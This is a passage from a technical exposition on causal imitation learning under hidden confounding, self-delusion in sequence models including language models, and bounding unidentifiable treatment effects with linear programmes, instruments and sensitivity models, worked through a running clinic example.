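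In the original clinic, the learner can do neither. To match the doctors' 0.645 by treating patients at random, it would have to treat a share of 0.633 if the severity clinic is the true model, and 0.5 if the coin-toss clinic is. Both clinics produce the same file, so no share computed from it can be right for both, even though the file includes the outcomes.

### The graphical condition

Zhang and colleagues prove that a condition on the diagram alone, the π-backdoor criterion, determines whether matching is possible. The criterion is met if the learner can observe, before acting, a set of variables W that blocks every path between A and Y that remains once the arrows out of A are deleted. Copying P(a | w) then matches the expert. If no such set exists, no policy matches the expert in every model with that diagram.

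This condition is close to the ordinary back-door criterion, but it requires the learner to observe the variables when it acts. A program that has severity in its data but cannot observe it in new patients therefore fails the condition, even though it can still estimate the effects.

Their driving example shows when the condition holds and when it fails. Drones film cars on a motorway, and a learner tries to copy how drivers accelerate, given the cars' speeds and positions. The drivers also reacted to the tail light of the car in front, which the drones can't see. If the light affects the outcome in any way other than through the driver's action, it leaves an open path from the action to the outcome, and the condition fails. In one model of this kind, the driver always gets a reward of 1 and the learner averages 0.5. If the light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, speeds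 and positions would block every path and the learner would do as well as the driver.

Giving the learner more context can make its imitation worse. In an experiment based on real motorway trajectories, the learner could use the speed of the car in front and the braking of a car in the left-hand lane. The braking was a collider because it depended on both a hidden cause of the driver's action and the weather, which also affected the reward. Using it opened a path between action and reward that had been blocked. Zhang and colleagues measured the total absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions, which was 0.0018 when the learner used only the speed and 0.2937 when it used both.

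Even when the diagram alone doesn't guarantee that the learner can match the expert, a match may still be possible with a particular set of data. In the clinic with the blood test, suppose the outcome of interest is five-year survival, which isn't recorded and depends on treatment and severity only through recovery. The front-door formula gives recovery rates of 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without. If the learner treats a randomly chosen proportion p of patients, the recovery rate is 0.55 + 0.15p. Setting p to 0.633 gives 0.645, the same recovery rate as the doctors', and therefore the same survival rate. Zhang and colleagues call a variable that plays the role of recovery a surrogate. In their test, which used images of handwritten digits as the mediator, this method's distance from the expert's reward distribution was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for plain cloning.

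A learner that knows recovery is good for survival should treat everyone. Matching the expert is the goal for a learner that doesn't know what the expert was trying to achieve but has reason to think the expert did it well. Knowing more about the equations can also make matching possible in more cases. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) studies this for diagrams in which some arrows are inactive in certain contexts, as the arrow from severity to treatment is on Sundays at the clinic.

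### Several decisions in a row

With a sequence of decisions, checking each one separately isn't enough. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂:

A₁ = U₁, W = U₁ ⊕ U₂, A₂ = W

Y = 1 if A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ U₂ = 0, and 0 otherwise

The expert always succeeds, because each coin appears twice in the sum and cancels. The learner has to choose A₁ without seeing U₁, and W alone carries no information about U₂, so the learner succeeds only half the time. Yet the diagram satisfies the standard back-door criterion for sequences.

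Kumor and colleagues' criterion works backwards from the last decision. It considers each action in the diagram as it would look if the learner already made all the later decisions. An action passes if it satisfies the π-backdoor condition in that diagram or no longer influences the outcome. They prove that the learner can match the expert if and only if every action passes, and they give an algorithm that finds suitable variables in polynomial time.

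The second option means that a later decision can make an earlier mistake harmless. Suppose the expert used hidden information to choose a first dose, and that dose affected only a reading the expert used to choose the second dose. A learner without that information will often get the first dose wrong. But if another variable, observed before the second dose, contains what the learner needs, the learner can use it to choose the second dose and ignore the reading. The first dose then makes no difference to the outcome.

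They tested this on 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In a diagram where the second action can correct for the first, the gap between expert and learner averaged 0.04 percentage points when the learner used variables chosen by their criterion and 0.26 points when it used everything it could observe. Even in a diagram where matching the expert is impossible, the gap averaged only 0.19 points. Random models seldom resemble the exclusive-or examples, so when the condition fails, the loss could be large but may typically be small.

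### Causal confusion

A clone can rely on the wrong variables even when nothing is hidden, a problem that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named causal confusion in 2019. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, describe it as a spurious correlation between the expert's actions and features of earlier states that did not cause them. For instance, a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. A clone that sees the previous action can predict the recorded actions well by repeating it, but then fail to brake when a pedestrian appears.

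In that setting, the expert and the learner observe the same variables, but the learner does not know the causal diagram. Work on hidden confounders instead assumes that the diagram is known but some of the variables are missing. Shao and colleagues connect the two settings by modelling the spurious correlation as a hidden confounder that affects both the earlier states and the current action.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested what happens when a misleading variable and a missing one occur together. A simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert sees which way the robot is facing. The learner instead gets a compass reading that depends on both the robot's direction and the wind but affects nothing else. In a second set of mazes, a humanoid robot walks through hidden tremors, and the learner gets a vibration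 sensor instead of information about the robot's balance.

Tagor and colleagues trained each method once with all the inputs and once with inputs chosen using an approximate version of the sequential criterion, which excludes the compass and the vibration sensor. Episodes lasted 1,000 or 2,000 steps, so they used only a short window of recent steps to keep the number of inputs manageable. The table gives success rates in per cent for cloning and for SQIL, which runs reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the expert's moves and 0 for the learner's own.

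| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, chosen inputs | SQIL, all inputs | SQIL, chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

In the four-legged mazes, the choice of inputs determined whether the learner nearly matched the expert or failed completely. The results for the large humanoid maze are weak evidence, because even the expert rarely succeeded there and the standard errors for both kinds of cloning exceed two points. Choosing the right inputs wasn't always sufficient. With the same chosen inputs, a method that trains the learner against a network trained to distinguish it from the expert fell from 74.1 per cent in the medium four-legged maze to 7.3 per cent in the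 large one.

These failures appeared only when the wind or the tremors followed a different distribution at test time than in the expert's records. When the distribution stayed the same, learners that used all the inputs did about as well as the others, and sometimes slightly better, because the compass helped them predict the expert. The experiment therefore shows how a hidden confounder makes a policy fragile when conditions change. The failure in the example of the driver with the unseen tail light is different, because it occurs even when conditions stay the same. Because the robot's direction is hidden, the exact matching condition fails in these mazes, so the learners that did well were approximating the expert, with no guarantee of matching it.

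### Confounders the expert saw and confounders the expert missed

Severity is a confounder that the expert saw, but other hidden variables affect the records without the expert's knowledge and need to be handled differently. Shao and colleagues use airline ticket prices as an example. The airline's experts set profit margins based on the season and upcoming events, which are missing from the data. Actual prices also vary with operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. A learner should respond to the season as the experts did, but not copy the fluctuations caused by costs.

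They write the recorded action at time t as

A_t = π(W_t, U_t) + ε_t

where W_t is the recorded state, U_t is what only the expert saw, and ε_t is noise that nobody saw and that also affects the states.

To account for U_t, the learner should base its policy on the whole history H_t, because past states and actions can reveal the season. The best it can do is the average of π(W_t, U_t) given H_t. This would not help at the clinic, where each patient comes only once, so there is no history to use.

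History alone does not deal with ε_t. If a learner predicts the recorded action from H_t, its prediction includes E[ε_t | H_t], which isn't zero, because recent states already carry traces of the noise. Shao and colleagues' remedy is to use older history as an instrument. They assume that the noise at time t is independent of everything up to k steps earlier, so that averaging over the older history removes it. The policy h they look for satisfies

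E[A_t − h(H_t) | H_{t−k}] = 0

Their algorithm first learns to simulate the last k steps from the older history, and then fits the policy to the simulated histories.

The new method was tested on a simulated ticket market and on three simulated robots that had to run at a changing target speed known only to the expert. Each learner had 20,000 recorded steps (40 runs of 500), and the noise lasted between 1 and 20 steps. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert without noise scores 1, plain cloning and cloning from histories both scored close to 0 in the ticket market, with errors orders of magnitude larger than those of the new method. Using instruments without history reduced the error, but the learner then responded only to an average season. Combining instruments with history worked best, especially when the noise lasted a single step. At 20 steps, the combination was hardly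 better than instruments alone, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about the current season.

The method requires additive noise and an upper limit on how long the noise lasts, which generally can't be verified from the data. Shao and colleagues advise caution in healthcare, where confounding is typically non-linear. They also prove an upper bound on how far the learner can fall short of the expert. One part of the bound shrinks with the learner's estimation error. The other part depends on how much of the expert's private information is missing from the history, and more data do not reduce it.

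### When a learner's own actions count as evidence

A learner that uses history to infer what the expert saw can go wrong once it is in charge, because the past actions in its history are then its own. The expert's recorded actions contain information about U, but the learner chooses its actions without seeing U.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the resulting error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box has probability 0.5 of containing the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. Let U be the box with the prize, A the box opened, and Y what is inside the opened box.

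A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, learns two things from records that omit U. The expert opens each box half the time, P(A=1) = 0.5, and whichever box the expert opens contains the prize:

P(Y=prize | A=a) = 1

Both are correct as predictions about the expert. Suppose the model now plays by drawing an action from P(A). Whether it opens box 1 or box 2, it then predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is 0.5, because a random draw contains no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

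The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Then P(U | do(a)) = P(U), and

P(Y=prize | do(A=a)) = Σᵤ P(Y=prize | A=a, U=u) · P(U=u) = 0.5

which is the back-door adjustment again. Ortega and colleagues describe self-delusion as unrelated to confounding in observational data, but the diagram is the clinic's, and the numbers go wrong in the same way. If a program treats a clinic patient at random and then conditions on the treatment as if a doctor had chosen it, it gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is severely ill and 0.54 that the patient will recover. The correct figures are 0.5 and 0.70.

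With one decision, the error spoils only the prediction. With several, it also affects what the learner does next. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit with five arms, where the best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose the learner happens to try arm 3 and gets nothing. The relative weight of the hypothesis that arm 3 is the best, against any one other arm, should be

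0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

But a learner that also counts its own choice as evidence multiplies this by 0.6/0.1 = 6 and gets 2, so an arm that has just failed looks twice as likely as any other to be the best.

In three runs of 20 rounds, a learner of this kind settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. In one run it picked arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. A learner that treated its past actions as interventions tried more arms and settled on the best one in all three runs. Three runs are too few to show how common the problem is, but the calculation above shows why it occurs. The corrected rule is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a bandit method. The learner draws a value of U from its current beliefs, then does what the expert would do if that value were true.

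Applying the rule directly requires a causal model that includes U. The right correction also depends on the direction of the arrows in that model. For example, if someone filled the boxes after seeing which one the player chose, the choice would be valid evidence about what the boxes contain.

A network can learn the corrected rule without an explicit model if an expert is available during training. At each step, the network predicts the expert's action and then acts on its own prediction. The expert, who sees U, says what they would have done, and the training penalises the network for giving that action a low probability. Because the network's own actions carry no information about U, it learns not to use them as evidence about U.

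This fails when the learner has only records of past cases. Once the learner picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the rest of that record no longer applies. The learner can't switch to another record that starts with its chosen action, because that record may come from a case with a different value of the confounder U. Ortega and colleagues stress that more records would not help, and they left learning from records alone as an open problem that needs assumptions about the confounder. The problem is minor when observations soon reveal U.

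### Tests on language models

One might expect language models to have this problem, because they are sequence models trained largely on text by people who knew things the text leaves out. Ortega and colleagues open with a conversation they made up, in which a fast-food assistant keeps insisting that cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer corrects it.

The most direct experiment, reported in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), used a simpler predictive model. The task had 15 levers, and the right setting of the last five depended on a hidden state that only the experts knew. A model trained on the experts' moves showed self-delusion when it chose the moves itself, and further training on its own outputs reduced the problem. Ortega and colleagues had warned that retraining a model on its own text would only confirm its delusions. The result is compatible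 with that warning if the new training data also include the environment's responses to the model's moves, which generated text alone does not.

To avoid self-delusion, a language model would at least have to distinguish its own words from other people's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models do this after the training that turns them into assistants. Entropy, the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next word, was three to four times lower when a model was continuing its own output than when it was reading text from elsewhere. Llama-3.1-70B had lower entropy on its own answers than on other models' answers to the same prompts, while the version without assistant training showed almost no difference. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. However, a deluded model would also become more confident after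 reading its own output, so the result shows that the models have the information they need to avoid self-delusion, but not that they use it.

Other experiments found that a model's earlier mistakes can cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of a list of numbers over many turns. When the researchers inserted more errors into a model's earlier answers, the model made more errors later, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors. This resembles self-delusion, with the carelessness of the text's author as the hidden variable. However, the task had no hidden information, and the experiment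 did not test that explanation.

A model can also generate its own observations by predicting the result of each possible action before choosing one. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) compared such predictions with real observations over 1,590 decisions. Real observations raised three models' accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points, while the models' own predictions changed it by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. This fits Ortega and colleagues' conclusion that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves, although here the predictions were mostly useless and did little harm. None of these experiments tested whether self-delusion leads language models to invent facts.

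## Bounds on an effect that cannot be identified

We can't identify the effect of treatment from the clinic's file, but we can bound it. Of every 1,000 patients, 270 took the treatment and recovered, so treating everyone would lead to at least 270 recoveries, regardless of what the doctors saw that is missing from the file. Another 230 took the treatment and did not recover, so treating everyone would lead to at most 770 recoveries. The causal effect of treatment, here the recovery rate if everyone were treated, therefore lies between 0.27 and 0.77 in every model that fits the file.

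### Filling in the outcomes nobody saw

The economist Charles Manski published this argument in 1990. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets it out, one splits the causal effect by the action each patient actually received, which leaves only the unseen outcomes unknown. Let h₁ be the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with the treatment, and h₀ the share of treated patients who would have recovered without it. Then

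E[Y | do(A=1)] = 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × h₁ = 0.27 + 0.5h₁

E[Y | do(A=0)] = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × h₀ = 0.375 + 0.5h₀

Setting the unknown shares to 0 and then to 1 gives intervals of 0.27 to 0.77 for treating and 0.375 to 0.875 for not treating. In the severity clinic, h₁ is 0.86 and h₀ is 0.35, which gives true effects of 0.70 and 0.55. In the coin-toss clinic, h₁ is 0.54 and h₀ is 0.75, and the true effects are the same two numbers.

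Each interval is as wide as the probability that the doctors did not take the action. If they had treated 95 per cent of patients, the interval for treating would be 0.05 wide and the interval for not treating 0.95 wide. If the file includes a context such as age, the same calculation works within each age group. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) uses that version for hospital patients. Splitting by age narrows the intervals for groups in which the doctors nearly always took the action, but it doesn't reduce the average width.

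The idea is older than its use in causal inference. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried it in 1953 on surveys with missing data and gave it up because the results were often very conservative.

### The same bounds from a linear programme

Zhang and Bareinboim derive these intervals in another way, which makes it easier to add assumptions later. They sort patients into the eight groups that Bellot and Dhir later used, by whether the doctors treat them and by response type (recovers never, only with the treatment, only without it, or always). The sizes of the groups are unknown, and the file supplies four equations:

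untreated never + untreated only-with = 0.125

untreated only-without + untreated always = 0.375

treated never + treated only-without = 0.23

treated only-with + treated always = 0.27

The effect of treating everyone is the total size of the only-with and always groups. Finding its smallest and largest values is a linear programme, meaning that both the quantity and the constraints are sums of the unknowns. The last equation fixes the treated patients' contribution at 0.27. The untreated patients contribute between 0 and 0.125 from the only-with group and between 0 and 0.375 from the always group, so the total again runs from 0.27 to 0.77. For either action, the solution is

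P(A=a, Y=1) ≤ E[Y | do(A=a)] ≤ 1 − P(A=a, Y=0)

Each column below is a complete model that reproduces the file:

| Group | Severity clinic | Treatment at its worst | Treatment at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, never recovers | 0.07 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Untreated, only with treatment | 0.055 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Untreated, only without | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Untreated, always recovers | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
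| Treated, never recovers | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Treated, only with treatment | 0.095 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Treated, only without | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Treated, always recovers | 0.175 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **Recovery rate if everyone gets the treatment** | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| **Recovery rate if nobody does** | 0.55 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The intervals are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same data could narrow them, because some models that fit the data reach each endpoint. Zhang and Bareinboim call it unexpected that a diagram with no missing arrows can restrict an effect at all. This would have surprised economists less, because Manski had published his intervals 27 years earlier.

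### Why these bounds never settle the choice

The table also shows how much better or worse treating could be than not treating. At worst the difference is 0.27 − 0.875 = −0.605, and at best it is 0.77 − 0.375 = 0.395. In terms of the file's four proportions,

lowest difference = −[P(A=1, Y=0) + P(A=0, Y=1)]

highest difference = P(A=1, Y=1) + P(A=0, Y=0)

The four proportions add up to 1, so the interval always has width 1. Its lower end can't be positive and its upper end can't be negative, so it always contains zero. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states the result for any outcome between 0 and 1. Without data, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1. The file halves that range but can never show which action is better.

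The same is true with more than two actions. For action a to be certainly better than action b, a's lower bound, P(a, Y=1), would have to exceed b's upper bound, 1 − P(b, Y=0). This is impossible, because the patients who received a and had Y=1 and those who received b and had Y=0 are separate groups, and together they would have to make up more than 100 per cent of all patients.

### Assumptions about direction

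Narrower bounds need assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each one shrinks the bounds, so that readers can see which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

Suppose the doctors tell the analyst that they gave the treatment to patients with worse prospects. Treated patients would then have done no better than untreated ones if both groups had received the same action, whichever it was, so h₁ is at least 0.54 and h₀ is at most 0.75. Economists call this assumption monotone treatment selection. A different assumption, monotone treatment response, is that the treatment never prevents a recovery, so the two only-without groups in the linear programme are empty.

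| Assumption | Treating | Not treating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.375 to 0.875 | −0.605 to 0.395 |
| Treated patients had worse prospects | 0.54 to 0.77 | 0.375 to 0.75 | −0.21 to 0.395 |
| Treatment never prevents a recovery | 0.645 to 0.77 | 0.375 to 0.645 | 0 to 0.395 |

If we know that the doctors treated sicker patients, the recorded difference of −0.21 is the worst case for the drug's effect. This assumption is useful, and the doctors could plausibly confirm it, but it does not settle the choice. The assumption in the last row does, but only because it comes close to assuming the answer. An analyst who worries that the drug might be harmful has no reason to accept it.

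### Bounds from an instrument

An instrument Z can narrow the intervals without any assumption about which way the treatment works. Suppose the receptionist tosses a coin to send each patient to a keen doctor or a cautious one. The keen doctor treats every severe case and 20 per cent of mild ones, and the cautious doctor treats 80 per cent of severe cases and no mild ones. Together they produce the clinic's usual file, but a record of who saw whom splits it in two:

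| | Treated, recovered | Treated, not recovered | Untreated, recovered | Untreated, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen doctor | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Cautious doctor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The coin toss makes the two groups of patients alike, so treating everyone would have the same effect in both. Based on the keen doctor's records, that effect is between 0.34 and 0.74. Based on the cautious doctor's, it is between 0.20 and 0.80. It must lie in both intervals, so it is between 0.34 and 0.74. By the same reasoning, the effect of not treating is between 0.43 and 0.83. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives the general rule, which is to take the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound.

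Zhang and Bareinboim (2020), in *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome*, credit James Robins and Manski with the first informative bounds of this kind. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl later found the tightest possible ones. Their linear programme combines the four response types with four ways a patient's treatment can depend on the instrument, which makes 16 groups. For a binary instrument with values z and z′, define

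S(z, z′) = P(Y=1 | z) + P(Y=1, A=a | z′) + P(Y=0, A≠a | z′)

The Balke–Pearl bounds on E[Y | do(A=a)] are then

lower end = the largest of P(Y=1, A=a | z) and S(z, z′) − 1

upper end = the smallest of 1 − P(Y=0, A=a | z) and S(z, z′)

where z is either value of the instrument and z′ is the other one. The terms with S change nothing in this example. They can matter only if some patients would get the treatment from the cautious doctor but not from the keen one. If there are no such patients, as *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* notes, the simple and the optimal bounds coincide.

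The difference between the actions still ranges from −0.49 to 0.31, because the two doctors treat too similar a share of their patients. If one treated 90 per cent of patients and the other 10 per cent, the interval for each action would be at most 0.1 wide. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that reporting only the bounds can hide useful findings. Here, the keen doctor's patients recover 3 percentage points more often and get the treatment 20 points more often. If the keen doctor treats everyone the cautious one would, the treatment raises recovery by 0.03/0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, among patients whose treatment depends on the doctor.

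Balke and Pearl's programme requires an outcome with finitely many values, and it grows quickly with the number of actions. Zhang and Bareinboim (2020) prove that the bounds don't change if we treat a patient's outcomes under different actions as independent, given how the patient's treatment responds to the instrument. With ten actions, a binary outcome and a binary instrument, this independence reduces the number of unknowns from 102,400 to about 2,000. Their approach also allows continuous outcomes with known limits.

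### Limiting how strongly the hidden variable acts

Many files contain no instrument. The analyst can then limit how much the hidden variables influenced the doctors' choices. The most common way is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, define it by a single number Λ (lambda), which is at least 1:

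1/Λ ≤ odds(A=1 | W, U) / odds(A=1 | W) ≤ Λ

The odds are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more. The analyst doesn't have to specify what U is or how many values it takes. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) extends the model to continuous actions such as doses.

At the clinic, the overall odds of treatment are 1 to 1. They are 9 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so Λ = 9. Gong and colleagues use the name "marginal sensitivity model" for a different limit, due to Paul Rosenbaum, which compares two patients with each other rather than each patient with the recorded average. On Rosenbaum's scale, the clinic's value is 81. The cap of 10 that ruled out the severity clinic earlier was on that scale, and a cap of Λ = 10 would have kept it. Tan (2022), in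 *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, compares the two models in detail.

Bayes' rule turns the limit on odds into a limit on the unseen outcomes. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, show that each outcome's probability among the untreated, had they received the treatment, is between 1/Λ and Λ times its probability among the treated. Of the treated patients, 46 per cent did not recover. So at least 0.46/Λ of the untreated would have failed to recover with the treatment, and h₁ is at most 1 − 0.46/Λ. Similarly, 25 per cent of untreated patients did not recover, so at most 0.25Λ of the treated would have failed to recover without the treatment, and h₀ is at least 1 − 0.25Λ. This gives

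upper end for treating = 0.27 + 0.5(1 − 0.46/Λ) = 0.77 − 0.23/Λ

lower end for not treating = 0.375 + 0.5(1 − 0.25Λ) = 0.875 − 0.125Λ

(For Λ above 3, the stricter limit h₀ ≥ 0.75/Λ applies.) The two ends both equal 0.645 at Λ = 1.84.

We can check this figure by building a model at the meeting point. Suppose the treatment does nothing and the doctors can partly foresee who will recover. Treated patients who were bound to recover make up 27 per cent of all patients, and untreated ones make up 37.5 per cent, so the odds of treatment in this group are 0.72. Among patients bound not to recover, the treated make up 23 per cent of all patients and the untreated 12.5 per cent, so the odds are 1.84. The model reproduces the file, no patient's odds differ from 1 by more than a factor of 1.84, and both actions have a recovery rate of 0.645.

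| Λ | Treating | Not treating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.69 to 0.79 | −0.34 to −0.07 |
| 1.84 | 0.42 to 0.645 | 0.645 to 0.81 | −0.39 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.83 | −0.47 to 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.86 | −0.56 to 0.33 |
| No limit | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.375 to 0.875 | −0.605 to 0.395 |

An analyst who assumes Λ = 1.5 concludes that withholding treatment is certainly better, which is false in the severity clinic. At Λ = 9 the intervals contain both true effects but are nearly as wide as with no assumption. They already contain both effects from about Λ = 3.3, because severity only partly determines who recovers. The assumption can therefore be wrong about how the doctors choose treatment and still give intervals that contain the true effects.

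The differences in the last column come from subtracting one interval from the other. This is legitimate only if a single model can reach both ends at once, which Dorn and Guo prove. The same does not generally hold in Rosenbaum's model. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) extends the proof to a wider family of limits on the treatment probabilities.

Dorn and Guo also show that an influential earlier method gives intervals that are too wide, even with unlimited data. The method reweights the treated patients to represent everybody but does not require the weights to add up to the right number of people. In the clinic example, its intervals start to overlap at about Λ = 1.60, where the 500 treated patients are weighted to represent roughly 1,076 people instead of 1,000. An analyst using this method would think the recorded ranking is more fragile than it is.

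Recording more variables can narrow the interval even when none of them is the confounder. Dorn and Guo find that, for normally distributed outcomes, the interval's width depends on how much the outcome varies after accounting for the recorded variables. If these variables and the action predicted the outcome perfectly, the effect would be identifiable whatever the value of Λ.

The analyst can also set limits on the outcome probabilities instead of on how the doctors choose treatment. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2024) uses the highest and lowest outcome probabilities that the hidden variables could produce. In the severity clinic these are 0.9 and 0.3. Substituting them for h₁ and h₀ gives a range of 0.42 to 0.72 for treating and 0.525 to 0.825 for not treating. These ranges overlap, so even the correct limits don't show which choice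 is better.

### Where Λ comes from

The file contains no information about Λ, which is 1 in the coin-toss clinic and 9 in the severity clinic. This is a serious objection to any analysis that picks one value of Λ and reports the resulting interval as a finding.

Analysts usually choose Λ by comparing the hidden variable with recorded ones. *Sensitivity to Unobserved Confounding in Studies with Factor-structured Outcomes* (2022) describes this benchmarking, in which an analyst adds a recorded variable to a model that predicts treatment and measures how far the odds of treatment move. Suppose the clinic's file gave patients' ages and the doctors had treated 60 per cent of older patients and 40 per cent of younger ones. Adding age would shift the odds by a factor of 1.5. An analyst who thought nothing unrecorded could matter more than age would set Λ = 1.5 and, as the table shows, confidently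 choose the wrong action. Benchmarking gives a sense of scale, but it cannot show that the hidden variable resembles the recorded ones, and at the clinic the variable that mattered most to the doctors was not recorded.

Λ also has to cover every patient. If one patient in a thousand had an allergy that ruled out the drug, and the file omitted it, Λ would be infinite, even though so few patients could barely change the averages. The benchmarking paper therefore also uses a limit that a small share of cases may exceed.

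It seems better to report the value of Λ at which the conclusion fails and let people who know the setting judge whether it is plausible. At the clinic that value is 1.84, equivalent to treating a type of patient 65 per cent of the time when the overall rate is 50 per cent. Anyone who had watched these doctors work would expect severity to affect treatment more than that. Asking the doctors how they would treat a few described cases could give a rough estimate of Λ without outcome data.

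### Computing the bounds with a trained network

Reporting bounds for a range of Λ means recomputing them many times, which is slow where no formula exists. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, train a network to predict the lower and upper bounds in one step from a dataset, a question and a sensitivity level. The networks described earlier output a distribution over the effect, but this one outputs only the bounds, because the distribution between them would come purely from the prior.

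The difficulty is producing correct answers to train on, because simulating a causal model does not give its bounds. For each simulated model, the researchers search for the distribution of the hidden variable that makes the effect as high or as low as possible, with a penalty for the confounding this requires. They then reduce the penalty over 50 steps, starting each search from the previous solution, which gives the bound at a range of sensitivity levels. Reusing solutions in this way was 1.9 times as fast as starting every search from scratch.

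Training the network took nearly 20 hours on 10,000 synthetic datasets of 1,024 cases each. On new synthetic data, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3 per cent of the time and the true lower bound 89.5 per cent of the time. But this network handles the marginal sensitivity model, for which Dorn and colleagues already have formulas, so the method would be most useful for other sensitivity models. For those, the paper tests the construction of training answers but not a finished network. The user has to choose the sensitivity level in every case.

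### Sampling the compatible models

Linear programmes can bound an effect only when it is a linear function of the unknowns. Gong and colleagues study a common nonlinear case, in which the analyst knows the distribution of U but not its value for each patient.

Imagine a third clinic with the usual file, whose only hidden confounder is a genetic marker that 90 per cent of patients carry. The back-door adjustment gives

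E[Y | do(A=1)] = 0.9 × P(Y=1 | A=1, carrier) + 0.1 × P(Y=1 | A=1, non-carrier)

Each recovery rate is a ratio of two unknown probabilities, so the problem can have several local maxima. One, with value 0.6075, occurs when the doctors treated every non-carrier and none of them recovered. Another, near 0.586, occurs when they treated hardly any non-carriers and those few recovered. An algorithm that only moves uphill may stop at the lower maximum.

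The full intervals are 0.4825 to 0.6075 for treating and 0.675 to about 0.844 for not treating. Because they do not overlap, withholding the treatment is the right choice in this clinic. The marker divides the patients too unevenly to reverse the recorded ranking. If half the patients carried it, the intervals would be as wide as they are without any assumption.

Gong and colleagues' method for such problems is a hit-and-run sampler, which wanders at random through the set of compatible models. Here a model consists of eight probabilities, one for each combination of action, outcome and marker. The method works like this:

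1. Start from any eight probabilities that match the file and the known share of carriers.
2. Draw a random direction, meaning a change to all eight numbers, and remove whatever part of it would alter a total that the constraints fix.
3. Calculate how far one can move forwards and backwards before a probability becomes negative or the model breaks another constraint. A formula gives both distances.
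4. Move to a random point on that line segment, with every point equally likely.
5. Compute the causal effect there, then repeat from step 2, keeping the smallest and largest effects found.

Gong and colleagues prove that the samples eventually spread evenly over the compatible models, and that the smallest and largest sampled effects converge in probability to the true bounds. The proof requires linear constraints, none of which repeats another, and a set of models that is non-empty, bounded and finite-dimensional, so the analyst has to use a finite approximation for continuous variables. The effect must also change continuously from model to model. This condition can fail in the marker example, because the formula divides by the probability of the action at each value of U, and some compatible models make that probability zero. The lower bound for not treating, 0.675, occurs at one of these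 models.

With many dimensions, random samples rarely come near the extremes. A second version of the algorithm therefore runs two ordinary optimisers from each sampled model, one to minimise the effect and one to maximise it. If these reliably find any local optimum from a starting point close enough to it, the estimates converge with probability 1. In a test with 10,000 sampled models and many local optima, the raw samples approached the bounds slowly, while the optimised ones clustered at both ends of the range.

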